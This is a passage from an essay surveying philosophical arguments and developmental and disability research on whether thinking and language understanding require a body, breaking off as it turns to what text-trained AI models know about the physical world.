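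Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a well-known language model of the time, with the bear emergency, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models did much better. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models now often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and that a superintelligent octopus should do better still.

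Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that enough text would make up for the lack of anything else. They replied that people constantly form new intentions, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a learner without understanding in their sense might still learn from many descriptions how ropes, levers and weights behave, and apply this to a catapult that nobody had described before, instead of memorising responses.

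No performance can refute the remaining claim, which is about meaning. Bender and Koller suggested that accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding if a program trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as programs trained on matched translations. This is consistent, but if we treat every success that way, a machine does not need understanding in their sense to do cognitive tasks.

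Their argument also doesn't require a body. In another example, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any data from running it, and must then work out a program's output. They concede that real code often includes tests that give the expected output for a given input, and that a learner able to recognise these tests would have partial grounding. Rewarding a model when its code runs correctly, as developers now do, adds to this grounding. They also accept that a learner could get some of the meaning of English from text paired with photographs.

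The octopus and the person with the dictionary both have bodies. So does the man in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" of 1980, Harnad's other example, who answers messages in Chinese by following rules without understanding a word. Since they all have bodies and still fail to understand, these stories cannot show that a body is what is missing. All three lack a connection between these particular symbols and the things they stand for. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded for this reason.

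### Language as something living bodies do

A more direct argument for the body comes from the enactive approach to cognitive science, which treats thinking as something a living creature does in dealing with its surroundings. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) apply this approach to language. They think that people who credit language models with mastering a language wrongly assume that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. They regard language as a practice, which they call "languaging", that includes gestures, tone of voice, hesitations and what people leave unsaid.

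Birhane and McGann name three features of this practice that they think language models lack. The first is embodiment, since speakers who misunderstand each other can fall back on experiences they share. The second is participation, since each remark is only part of a joint activity, such as a job interview, in which both people are already coordinating their behaviour before either speaks. The third is precariousness. A living body has to keep acting to avoid breaking down, and people also risk injury and exploitation by others, so they have something at stake in what they say. On this account, the simplest genuine language use is more like playing with a baby who can't yet talk than like printing a grammatical sentence.

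They compare talking to a chatbot with exploring a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player walks. The player never reaches the edge, but the surfaces of objects blur up close because the game has no more detail to show. They argue that a chatbot, similarly, can always produce more text but turns vague or false when pressed for specifics. They also show a conversation from April 2023 in which ChatGPT failed to carry a clarification from one answer into the next.

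They conclude that language models are not linguistic agents in the way humans are. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the models can't do what people do with language. Only the video-game comparison implies that models will fail at tasks, and it is weaker now that chatbots can keep track of much longer conversations, and can look things up or examine a photograph when someone asks for detail. Their best remaining point is that a machine may never have had some of the experiences people write about. A chatbot has no stomach, so it may never have felt nausea, even if it has read everything that patients have written about it.

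### Thinkers with no senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think but have never been able to sense anything. He defines sensing broadly, as anything that involves input from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representation, and he includes the body's awareness of its own position and internal state. This breadth makes the opposing claim, that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense at some time, easier to defend, because almost any contact with the world or the body would meet the requirement.

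In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna described a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they cannot touch. Avicenna held that the man would still know that he existed. Chalmers notes that the man is not quite a pure thinker, since he could see if someone uncovered his eyes and might feel his own body from within. He suggests imagining instead an AI system with no inputs that thinks about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

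He argues that such a being is conceivable, and that what is conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference. He looks for a defeater among theories that tie thought to the senses, the surroundings or the body. In each case he finds it plausible that some thoughts depend on these things, but not that all thoughts do. The concept of red may well depend on seeing, but there is no obvious reason why the concept of two should. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who argues that all human concepts have a sensory basis, allows that AI systems might have concepts without one.

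A pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, and could speculate that something outside it was causing its thoughts. It could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", and perhaps not "walking" or "dancing" either. It would also have trouble thinking about Barack Obama or water, because nothing would connect it with them. Chalmers then adds the ability to read and write. The thinker still would not fully grasp "red", but if it received sentences about Obama it could think about him, because a chain of speakers would connect it to him. We think about people we know only from newspapers in the same way.

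That loss might not affect its performance. Philosophers discuss Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Chalmers agrees that she gains a new experience and a new concept when she first sees red. But if she is an ideal reasoner, he doubts that she can answer any question she couldn't answer before. No real person or machine reasons ideally, so experiments would be needed to find out how much the experience would help them.

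Chalmers calls his arguments far from conclusive and does not claim that language models think. Their weakest step is inferring that something is possible because we can conceive of it. Shanahan observes that people find minds without bodies very easy to imagine, and religions have long described gods, angels and ghosts. That ease may reflect an old habit of thought rather than insight into what could exist.

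Even if pure thinkers are possible, the argument addresses only whether a mind can think without senses, not how it could develop that ability. Avicenna's man and Chalmers's arithmetician both come into being fully formed. Chalmers thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think.

### How text could be about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain how a machine trained on text could use words that refer to things. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does arithmetic on the vectors. Training adjusts the numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Unlike Harnad's symbols, the vectors are not arbitrary, but they still seem to relate only to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

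"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five things that researchers call "grounding". For the word "dog", referential grounding connects the word to actual dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the feel of stroking a dog. Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry". Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they have the same animal in mind. Epistemic grounding connects the word to entries in a store of facts about dogs.

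They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor, and it connects the word "dog" to a mental picture without explaining what makes the picture a picture *of* dogs. Harnad saw part of this difficulty when he wrote that an image in a camera does not by itself mean the thing it shows. If they are right, giving a machine vision is not enough to give its words meaning.

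Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for referential grounding, taken from theories that tie meaning to selection. An internal state of the system must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have favoured that state *because* it carries the information. Suppose a pattern inside a language model is active when a passage is about Paris. Text carries information about Paris because people who knew the city wrote it. If developers then train the model to answer truthfully, and the training preserves the pattern because it helps the model get facts about Paris right, the pattern meets both conditions. They suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as when a model trained on lists of board-game moves comes to track the position on the board.

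In a later blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeat that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In their view, adding a language model to a robot just to translate spoken commands into movements gives the model's words no new connection to the world. They are more interested in recent robots whose training combines vision, action and success at tasks, because that training can select internal states for their usefulness in action.

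One commenter on the post objected that tracking the world is not the same as understanding it, as people also say about the thermostat. Coelho Mollo and Millière had already said that their account concerns only reference, and that reference is probably not enough for understanding. Cojocariu (2023) makes a deeper objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, arguing that grounding is something organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection to the world but cannot create it.

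Both sides can accept that the model is connected to Paris through people with bodies. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that much of our own knowledge is also second-hand, such as what we learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and diagrams, but they admit that a language model's *complete* dependence on other people is a substantial difference. In Harnad's example, "zebra" inherits its grounding from words the same child has already grounded, whereas a language model has to inherit all its grounding from other minds. Chalmers's example of Obama makes such inheritance plausible for reference. The example also suggests that words need embodied speakers somewhere in their history, which is a version of the inheritance objection, but it doesn't suggest that every user of the words must have a body.

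### Intelligence without embodiment, premise by premise

Ma and Narayanan turn from the meaning of words to intelligence as a whole. They collect five established definitions of intelligence, identify four properties that together would satisfy all of them, and argue that a program could have each one without a body:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
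2. Motivation means treating some states of the world as better than others. This requires grounding, since bare symbols have no order of merit, but the states can be digital.
3. Prediction does not even require grounding, because language models predict text very well from its statistics alone.
4. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes. The surroundings must follow consistent rules, but they need not be physical.
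5. Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad and a way to get more of the good ones. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go by trial and error had both.

They conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. As an example, they imagine a language model that has to earn a set amount of money online in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and builds small software tools, compares what each activity earns, and does more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human moves the money, completes identity checks and gets the model past websites that block bots, but all the ideas must come from the model. The example is convincing about planning, but it also shows how often work in a world made for people requires someone with a body.

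The definition of intelligence is the argument's main weakness, and Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They do not specify how much of each of the four properties intelligence requires. A chess program has a goal, predicts what will follow a move, learns the effects of its own moves and improves with practice, so it seems to qualify as intelligent, but it can only play chess. The argument therefore shows only that *some* intelligence needs no body, which few people would deny. Human-level general intelligence requires a high level of all four properties across almost every kind of cognitive task, and showing that a program can have each property in some task does not show that one program can meet that requirement.

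They also dismiss too quickly the objection that only a body can provide physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects balance, slide, bend and break. Their first reply is that intelligence doesn't need it, because they treat intelligence as mastery of one's own surroundings, and a program that works only with files and websites handles no physical objects. But people use physical intuition in a lot of desk work, such as checking the assembly instructions for a bookcase or noticing that a witness's account of an accident is impossible. A program without it would fail at cognitive tasks that most adults find easy, however well it mastered its own surroundings.

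Their second reply, that a program could learn physical intuition from recordings, is more promising. They cite systems that learned facts about gravity from images alone. They also use the sampling theorem to answer the worry that digital data is too coarse to capture a continuous world. The theorem states that one can rebuild a continuous signal exactly from separate measurements taken at more than twice its highest frequency. People hear little above 20,000 vibrations a second, so about 40,000 measurements a second are enough to preserve everything audible in a concert.

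The theorem shows that a recording can contain the information, but not that anyone has recorded it. Nobody has written down everything a cyclist's muscles do, and a microphone would not pick it up. Ma and Narayanan concede that learning physical intuition without a body would be extremely inefficient, and that a body may be the only *tractable* way to get it. If so, human-level intelligence would require a body in practice, unless much more data and computing can make up for the inefficiency.

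### The alien, the vat and Stephen Hawking

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued in *Nature* that current AI is generally intelligent, regard the demand for a body as an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They write that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also give Stephen Hawking as an example.

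Will Conner, who disclaims any expertise, objected to each part of this in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Conner thinks the charge of bias is unfair, because no serious expert says that intelligence requires a *human* body, and many are willing to call some molluscs intelligent. Conner also accuses the four of treating "intelligent" as if it meant "generally intelligent". We might call the alien intelligent without agreeing that it could do almost everything a human mind can. Another commenter, Daniel Story, added that the four use humans as the standard in their own definition of general intelligence, so they have little ground to object when other people do the same.

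Conner suggests that people consider a body necessary because general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. That is a good reason to require interaction but not yet a reason to require a body, because a program that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again is also adapting to feedback.

The alien is the least informative of the three examples. Hearing someone only by radio does not make them disembodied, and stipulating that the alien has no body assumes the point in dispute, that such a mind is possible. In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a reason to distrust our impression that the alien is intelligent. An enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message would answer just as well, and nobody would call the table intelligent. We judge by both the answers and what we know about their source, and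 we would presume that an alien had evolved somewhat as we did. So we may call it intelligent partly because we assume it has a body or once had one. The example shows that people don't need to see a body before they credit someone with intelligence. But since someone had to physically build the radio, it is no evidence that a mind could arise without a body.

The brain in a vat seems to be a cleaner case. In the usual version, described in *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2012), surgeons move your brain into a tank of nutrients and connect its nerves to a supercomputer, which sends it exactly the signals your body used to send. You are supposed to notice no difference. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) argue in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* that for this to work, the vat would have to feed the brain, remove its waste, keep its chemistry in balance and respond from moment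 to moment to the signals it sends out. They conclude that any vat able to do all this would be a surrogate body, and that its occupant would be an embodied agent rather than a bare brain.

If they are right, a brain in a vat is not an example of a mind operating without a body. But they are writing about consciousness and about brains. A machine that thinks might not share a brain's needs, just as a mechanical pump can move blood without the oxygen and nutrients that a living heart requires. The vat does help to separate two kinds of embodiment. A brain wired to a simulated beach would keep something like internal embodiment, because the vat would still regulate its chemistry, but it would lose contact with the physical world. If it went on thinking normally, that would suggest that a developed mind can operate without such contact. It would not show how a mind arises, because the brain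 had already developed in a body.

Hawking is the only real case, and Conner objects to comparing him to a brain in a vat, because Hawking was an embodied human who acted for himself with the help of technology. Since he grew up able to move, his case bears on whether a mind can keep operating with little movement, not on whether it can arise that way. On Harnad's account, he had grounded words like "heavy" and "fall" long before he had to communicate through a machine.

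## How much does human learning depend on having and moving a body?

Stephen Hawking learned what "heavy" and "fall" mean while he could still lift things and drop them. A child who had never lifted anything might learn the same words another way, or might not learn them at all. Moving could simply help children learn, it could be the way nearly all children learn but not the only way, or it could be required for learning certain things. Comparing babies who crawl with babies who don't can suggest that crawling helps. To find out whether an experience is required, researchers have to study people who have lacked it from birth. If even one of them learns anyway, it is not required.

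### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on ten pairs of kittens raised in the dark. The kittens could see only during the three hours a day they spent on a small carousel. One kitten of each pair walked, and its movements pulled the other around in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on the "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The walkers avoided the deep side, but the riders did not distinguish between the two sides. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight.

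In a later experiment by Held's team, described in *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020), each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. It then passed the cliff test with its walking eye and failed with its riding eye, which makes it hard to argue that riding had just made the kittens timid. In another experiment, kittens that had only ridden got a chance to walk for a few hours a day. They learned a simple visual skill, stretching out their paws towards an approaching surface, but needed many more hours than kittens that had always walked.

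Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the original result. One team suspected that the riders were bored, so it gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. The kittens that paid attention learned to see depth without walking, while kittens that got the same light but had nothing to attend to did not. Held could explain the go-cart drivers' success, since they controlled their own motion, but the success of the kittens that watched toy cars is harder for him to explain. It suggests that walking helped mainly by giving a kitten a reason to look.

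Researchers raised similar doubts about Held's experiments on adults. Volunteers wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They learned to correct for the shift when they moved their own hands, but not when an experimenter moved their hands. Later studies found that people could adapt when someone else moved them, and sometimes without any movement. The psychologist Irving Rock concluded that moving oneself matters only because it "allows for certain kinds of information to be registered".

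Bermejo and colleagues resist that conclusion and hold that learning to perceive requires some kind of activity. But they count shifting one's attention as activity, and their examples include almost completely paralysed patients who learn to operate a computer with brain signals. On that reading, the activity doesn't require legs or hands, and a program that chose which part of a picture to examine next might meet the requirement.

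### Crawling and hidden toys

Psychologists can't raise babies in the dark to study how experience affects learning, so they compare babies of the same age who differ in experience. In a common test, the A-not-B task, an experimenter hides a toy several times in one place, A, and the baby finds it there. The experimenter then hides it in another place, B, while the baby watches. Young babies usually keep searching at A.

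*The role of locomotion in psychological development* (2013) reports a study of 8.5-month-olds by Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos. After a three-second delay, 76% of babies who had been crawling or using a wheeled baby-walker for at least nine weeks searched correctly at B, compared with 13% of babies who could not yet move around. Babies who crawl early may be ahead in everything, but a walker can let babies who aren't ahead move around too. The comparison is still imperfect, since parents decided who used a walker. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (2014) describes a study of 7.5-month-olds in which babies with less than four weeks' experience of moving around did no better than babies with none. This suggests that the benefit comes from practice, not from whatever brain growth makes crawling possible.

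Campos and colleagues reviewed the early work in 2000 in "Travel Broadens the Mind". Since then, researchers have tried training babies to crawl. *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants* (2023) describes eight weeks of practice on a miniature skateboard that supports the baby's body. The trained babies crawled sooner, and they later scored higher for general development, particularly communication. Such an experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of early and late crawlers, but the scores came from a questionnaire for parents, whose hopes for their children may have biased their answers.

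Part of the benefit of moving seems to come through other people. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review from February 2026, cites a study of 50 babies at 11 and 13 months. Walkers were more likely than crawlers to reach distant objects, carry them and take them to their mothers. Caregivers also treat a baby differently once it can move around, which changes what it hears and sees. If that is how movement helps, an attentive adult might give a child who can't move some of the same experience.

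Some of the learning is also very specific to the body. Karen Adolph, who studies how infants move, found that babies who have learned to avoid risky drops while crawling do not automatically avoid them when they begin to walk. They seem to learn what their bodies can do in one posture at a time rather than a general rule about drops. A machine without a body would have no use for most of that knowledge.

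Children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, provide a direct test of whether crawling is necessary. Those with type 2 can sit but never stand or walk on their own. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (2024) lists a study in which 12 toddlers with type 2 searched for hidden objects as well as other toddlers did. The group was too small to rule out a modest difference, and the children may have learned the skill later than usual. But they did learn it, so crawling can speed up learning this skill but isn't necessary for it.

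### Sticky mittens

Most babies begin to reach for things successfully at four to six months. The psychologist Amy Needham and colleagues tried to give three-month-olds this experience early, using Velcro mittens that let them pick up Velcro-covered toys just by swatting. Parents played this game with their babies for ten minutes a day for two weeks. Afterwards, the trained babies reached for toys seven times in four minutes and untrained babies five times, according to *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020), which also reviews 17 later studies.

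The claim that sticky mittens teach babies to reach has not held up well. In one influential study, trained babies increased the share of the test they spent reaching and grasping from 12% to 30%, while babies who only watched a parent move the toys went from 5% to 12%. But the trained babies had started out reaching more than twice as much. *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* (2016) describes another experiment, which compared sticky mittens with ordinary ones. Only the babies in ordinary mittens ended up reaching significantly more than babies with no practice.

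van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) then ran a larger trial, *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, and published their plan before collecting any data. They divided 96 Swedish three-month-olds equally into a mitten group, a group that watched and a group with no training. The mitten group made 83 reaches in total before the two weeks and 124 after. The untrained group went from 84 to 133. Klaus Libertus, who had run some of the earlier studies with positive results, observed some of the training by video, so the failure is hard to blame on parents who misunderstood the instructions.

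The evidence that mittens help babies understand *other people's* reaching is stronger. In a test devised by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, a baby watches someone repeatedly reach for one of two toys until the baby loses interest. The toys then swap places. If the baby looks longer when the person reaches for the other toy than when the person reaches to a new place for the first toy, the baby apparently saw the earlier reaches as aimed at the first toy. Three-month-olds ordinarily show no such difference, but they do after playing with the mittens for 200 seconds. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies in which the training improved how babies perceived others' actions. The improvement is narrow, though. In one study it disappeared when the test used different toys from the training.

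It is less clear that the babies learn from the feeling of moving. Liu (2019) found that untrained three-month-olds notice when someone reaches inefficiently, although the effect is larger in babies who have worn the mittens. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, reports that babies with no experience of reaching can infer the goal of a reach. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, accept that the training may work by giving babies extra information, for example about what happens when a hand touches a toy. If so, a baby might get the same information by watching something clear and interesting enough, as the kittens did with the toy cars. AI researchers have tried a version of this by training models on recordings from cameras that children wore.

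### Children who have hardly ever moved

Children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) type 1, the most severe common form, never sit without support, and many cannot hold up their heads or speak. Until recently, most died before the age of two. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021) reported the test results of 22 survivors, aged 3 to 11, none of whom had received the new drugs, in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*. The examiner pointed to each possible answer in turn, and the child signalled yes or no by making a sound or by moving an eyebrow or the eyes.

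The children's median IQ was 120 on a test of finding the missing piece of a pattern, and none scored below 100. Thirteen of them also completed a grammar test, in which they heard a sentence and chose the picture that matched it. Their median score was exactly average for Italian children. Muscle strength strongly predicted how well a child could speak, but had almost no correlation with IQ (0.015, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

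These children were not typical of the disease. The clinic had seen 74 patients with type 1, but the study included only those in stable health who could signal yes and no and whose records were complete. This excluded any child who could not learn to signal, so 120 is not a reliable average for SMA. The selection matters much less to whether movement is necessary for learning. If reasoning about patterns or understanding grammar required a child to have crawled, walked or handled objects freely, none of these children should have managed it.

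Other early studies had similar results. In *Toddling into language* (2002), Woll and Sieratzki found that toddlers with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) had normal vocabularies and unusually advanced grammar. They suggest that these toddlers build up grammar while other toddlers are busy with the physical world. The largest study covered by the systematic review *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (2019) found normal intelligence in 96 children and adolescents, though only 18 had type 1 SMA and some of those were borderline cases.

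Research on type 1 since the new drugs arrived is less encouraging. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found intellect mostly preserved in the milder types but very uneven in type 1. In one study, 11 of 20 treated children scored below the normal range. In another, 12 untreated children matched pictures, letters and numbers more slowly and less accurately than healthy children, even though they answered by looking at a screen and did not need their hands. Those with better social functioning did better, so the researchers suspected that the children had interacted too little with the world around them.

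*Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, October 2026) investigated which movements matter in 32 treated toddlers with type 1. Their median cognition score was 85, against a norm of 100. Toddlers with better hand control scored higher on cognition (a correlation of 0.65) and language (0.75), but whole-body strength made no significant difference. This fits the idea that children develop concepts by handling things.

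This result is also what we would expect if the disease damaged the hands and the brain together. Gnazzo and colleagues point out that cells throughout the body use the protein that people with SMA lack, and that a shortage of it impairs the growth of new brain cells in laboratory models. Some items in the toddlers' cognitive test also involve reaching for objects. The treated toddlers could generally move far more than the children in Zappa and colleagues' study, but scored much lower. If immobility itself held back thinking, they should have scored higher. The tests, the ages and the selection of children all differed, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it counts against any simple rule that more movement produces more intelligence.

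Cerebral palsy, which results from damage to the developing brain, helps to separate the effects of immobility from those of brain damage. Most comprehension tests for young children require them to speak or handle toys, so a child who understands may still fail (*The UK C‐BiLLT*, 2025). Geytenbeek, Vermeulen and colleagues gave 87 non-speaking children a computer test that avoids this problem (*Comprehension of spoken language in non‐speaking children with severe cerebral palsy*, 2015). Some had the spastic form, which makes muscles stiff, and others the dyskinetic form, which causes movements they cannot control. Among the younger children, 52% of those with dyskinetic palsy understood speech at a normal level for their age, but none of those with spastic palsy did.

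Both groups had severe difficulty moving, so immobility alone cannot explain such a large gap. The location of the brain damage probably explains more of it. Even so, most of the children were behind. Geytenbeek, Heim and colleagues (2015) examined 68 of the same children more closely in *Spoken language comprehension of phrases, simple and compound-active sentences in non-speaking children*. The children learned to understand types of sentence in the usual order but much more slowly, and were still improving at twelve. Their brain damage, immobility and the difficulty of talking with them could all have contributed to the delay.

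### Hands, faces and colours

When we watch someone pick up a cup, parts of our brains that control our hands become active. "Motor simulation" theories hold that we recognise what other people are doing by silently imitating it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021) explains that people born without arms provide an obvious test of these theories, since they have never made a hand movement themselves.

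The psychologists Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza found that people born without arms recognised and remembered hand actions as efficiently as anyone else. Their later paper, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), reported that people born without arms again recognised mimed hand actions normally. But when the researchers reduced the actions to a few moving dots of light, the same people were worse at recognising arm movements than leg movements. Having arms apparently helps people recognise arm movements when there is little visual detail.

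Similarly, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) reports that some people whose faces had been paralysed since birth could recognise expressions as efficiently as other people. It calls this an "existence proof" that vision can be enough. According to the paper, they may have developed unusually good vision to compensate, and most people may still use motor simulation. Neither possibility would make simulation necessary.

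Studies of people born blind can show how much someone can learn about the visible world without seeing it. The psychologist Marina Bedny and colleagues asked 20 people born blind to sort and rank animals by size, shape, texture and colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes how their answers partly matched those of sighted people. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be bigger than cows.

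The blind and sighted groups disagreed most about colour, even though colour is the easiest feature for sighted people to describe. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. Bedny's group concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a bat is a small furry mammal that flies can infer much about how it looks, but not that it is brown.

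Blind people also understand a lot about colour. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) reports that their understanding is closest to that of sighted people for natural things, such as bananas, and for objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs. They do less well on objects that could be any colour. In an older study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

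In a preregistered study from October 2025, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, blind and sighted people conveyed words with silent gestures and listed the features of things. Blind participants gestured less than sighted ones for animals and for objects too large to handle, but just as much for things people hold, such as a banana. The two groups shared most of their knowledge and differed in the details. For the tasks that make up human-level general intelligence, this suggests that losing a sense leaves gaps in particular areas but preserves the general ability to reason about the world.

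### Learning through touch

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months, and Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, lost hers at two. Marie Heurtin, born in France in 1885, was deaf and blind from birth. Their teachers all taught them through touch. Samuel Gridley Howe stuck labels with raised letters on Bridgman's spoons and keys. Anne Sullivan spelled words into Keller's palm. A nun taught Heurtin a sign for her favourite pocketknife by taking the knife away and returning it when Heurtin made the sign. Keller later earned a university degree and wrote a dozen books.

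Keller and Bridgman could have kept something from the time when they could see and hear, so Heurtin is the better test of whether learning a language requires either sense. She learned to sign and to read Braille. Accounts of her education come mostly from her teachers, and nobody gave her anything like a modern test, but the accounts leave little doubt that a child can learn a language without ever seeing or hearing. They also show that she depended heavily on touch. Her lessons consisted of handling objects, feeling another person's hands and making movements that got a response. These cases suggest that one sense can substitute for another, and that touch and movement become more important when the other senses are missing.

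### Acting out a sentence

Motor simulation theories also cover language. On this view, you understand "Courtney handed you the notebook" partly by running the brain activity you would use to take a notebook. The best-known evidence is the action-sentence compatibility effect, which the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. People read sentences and indicated whether they made sense by moving a hand towards the body or away from it. They were quicker when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved a hand towards the body after reading the notebook sentence. *Spatial and Motor Aspects in the "Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect"* (2021) notes that the original experiment found the effect even with abstract sentences.

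Other researchers often failed to find the effect, so Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) organised the study reported in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. Eighteen laboratories tested more than a thousand people, and the average effect was close to zero. A study of that size should have detected even a small effect.

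*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (2023) defends simulation by pointing out that the results in almost every laboratory clustered around two values, one showing the expected faster responses and the other slower ones, which cancelled out in the average. The paper suggests that the procedure was too complicated, since people had to listen to the sentences, decide each time whether to respond at all, and follow a new signal telling them which way to move. This might be right, but the theory predicted that a sentence matching the movement would make people faster. Until someone can predict when it will make them slower, the two clusters don't support the theory.

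Even if the effect is real, the wording of the test sentences might explain it. *Sentence-based mental simulations* (2022) points out that they often end in phrases such as "to you" or "to Andy". Those words alone might bring a direction to mind just before the hand moves. A reader could react to them without simulating what the sentence means, and might well have understood the sentence already.

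Brain scans cannot show whether the motor system contributes to understanding, because its activity might be a by-product. In *Vicarious motor activation during action perception*, Avenanti, Candidi and Urgesi (2013) make this point about watching actions, and argue that researchers need to interfere with the motor areas or study people in whom they are damaged. In 2005 Friedemann Pulvermüller and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the areas that control the arms or the legs while people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Stimulating the arm area made people quicker to recognise words for arm actions than words for leg actions, and stimulating the leg area did the opposite. So the motor areas can influence how fast someone recognises a word, but understanding a paragraph about football takes much more than recognising that "kick" is a word.

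Brain damage provides a stricter test. In 2007 Gioia Negri and colleagues studied 37 stroke patients. Those who had trouble using everyday objects also tended to have trouble recognising the objects or mimed uses of them, as simulation theories predict. But some patients who could no longer use objects properly still recognised both the objects and the mimes normally. An adult can therefore lose the ability to perform an action and still know what it is. These patients had used their hands for decades before their strokes, so they show only what the mind needs to operate once it has learned. The people born without arms show that someone can also acquire such knowledge without ever performing the action.

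### What all these people still have

Nearly every child learns by moving. *Toward a Causal Science of Early Play?*, a review from July 2025, takes as a basic premise that infants learn "in and through their bodies". The evidence from disability is consistent with this, but it also shows that children can learn in other ways when they can't learn by moving.

This evidence does not show that these people could do without a body. The children in Zappa and colleagues' study had eyes, ears and skin, and 15 of the 22 drove powered wheelchairs with small hand movements. People born without arms have legs, and some use their feet for what other people do by hand. Heurtin could not see or hear, but she could touch and move. All of them also had what may be the most basic kind of embodiment, a living body that gets hungry, tired and hurt and has to keep itself going. No disability removes this internal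 embodiment, so these studies cannot show whether intelligence needs it.

They also test one loss at a time, or at most two or three. A person can survive losing either kidney but not both. Sight, hearing, touch and movement might each be dispensable in the same way, as long as enough of the others remain.

Other people taught these learners much of what they could not learn through their own sight or movement. Blind people learn about colour in a language that sighted people made, and every child in these studies had parents or teachers who could see and walk and who adapted to what the child could do. So the studies do not show whether a whole community of people without sight or movement would have developed the same concepts. They suggest only that one person can acquire many of them from others, which is also the inheritance objection's claim about language models.

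A child's brain may also give it an advantage over a machine. Natural selection shaped human brains over millions of years in ancestors that moved, saw and handled things, and a child may be born prepared to learn about objects, space and other people. If so, a child with SMA needs less experience than a system that starts without this preparation. The untrained babies in Liu's experiments could be an example, although they might have learned about reaching by watching adults.

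A person who had never had any sense or movement would be the decisive case for humans, but no such person is known, and creating one would be monstrous. Chalmers expects that such a person would never learn to think, and he is probably right. That still would not settle whether machines need a body, because a young brain needs stimulation to develop normally. Kittens that grow up with one eye covered, for example, lose much of the brain's response to that eye. A person without senses might therefore fail to think because their brain had not developed properly, whereas a computer does not deteriorate without sensory input.

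## What do AI systems trained without bodies know about the physical world?

A language model trained only on text has never seen, heard, touched or moved anything, whereas the people in the disability studies lacked only some of these abilities. People with bodies wrote the text, but tests of such a model can still show how much about the physical world those people put into words. Tests of models that also learn from pictures and video can show what the text left out.

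### Rating thousands of words

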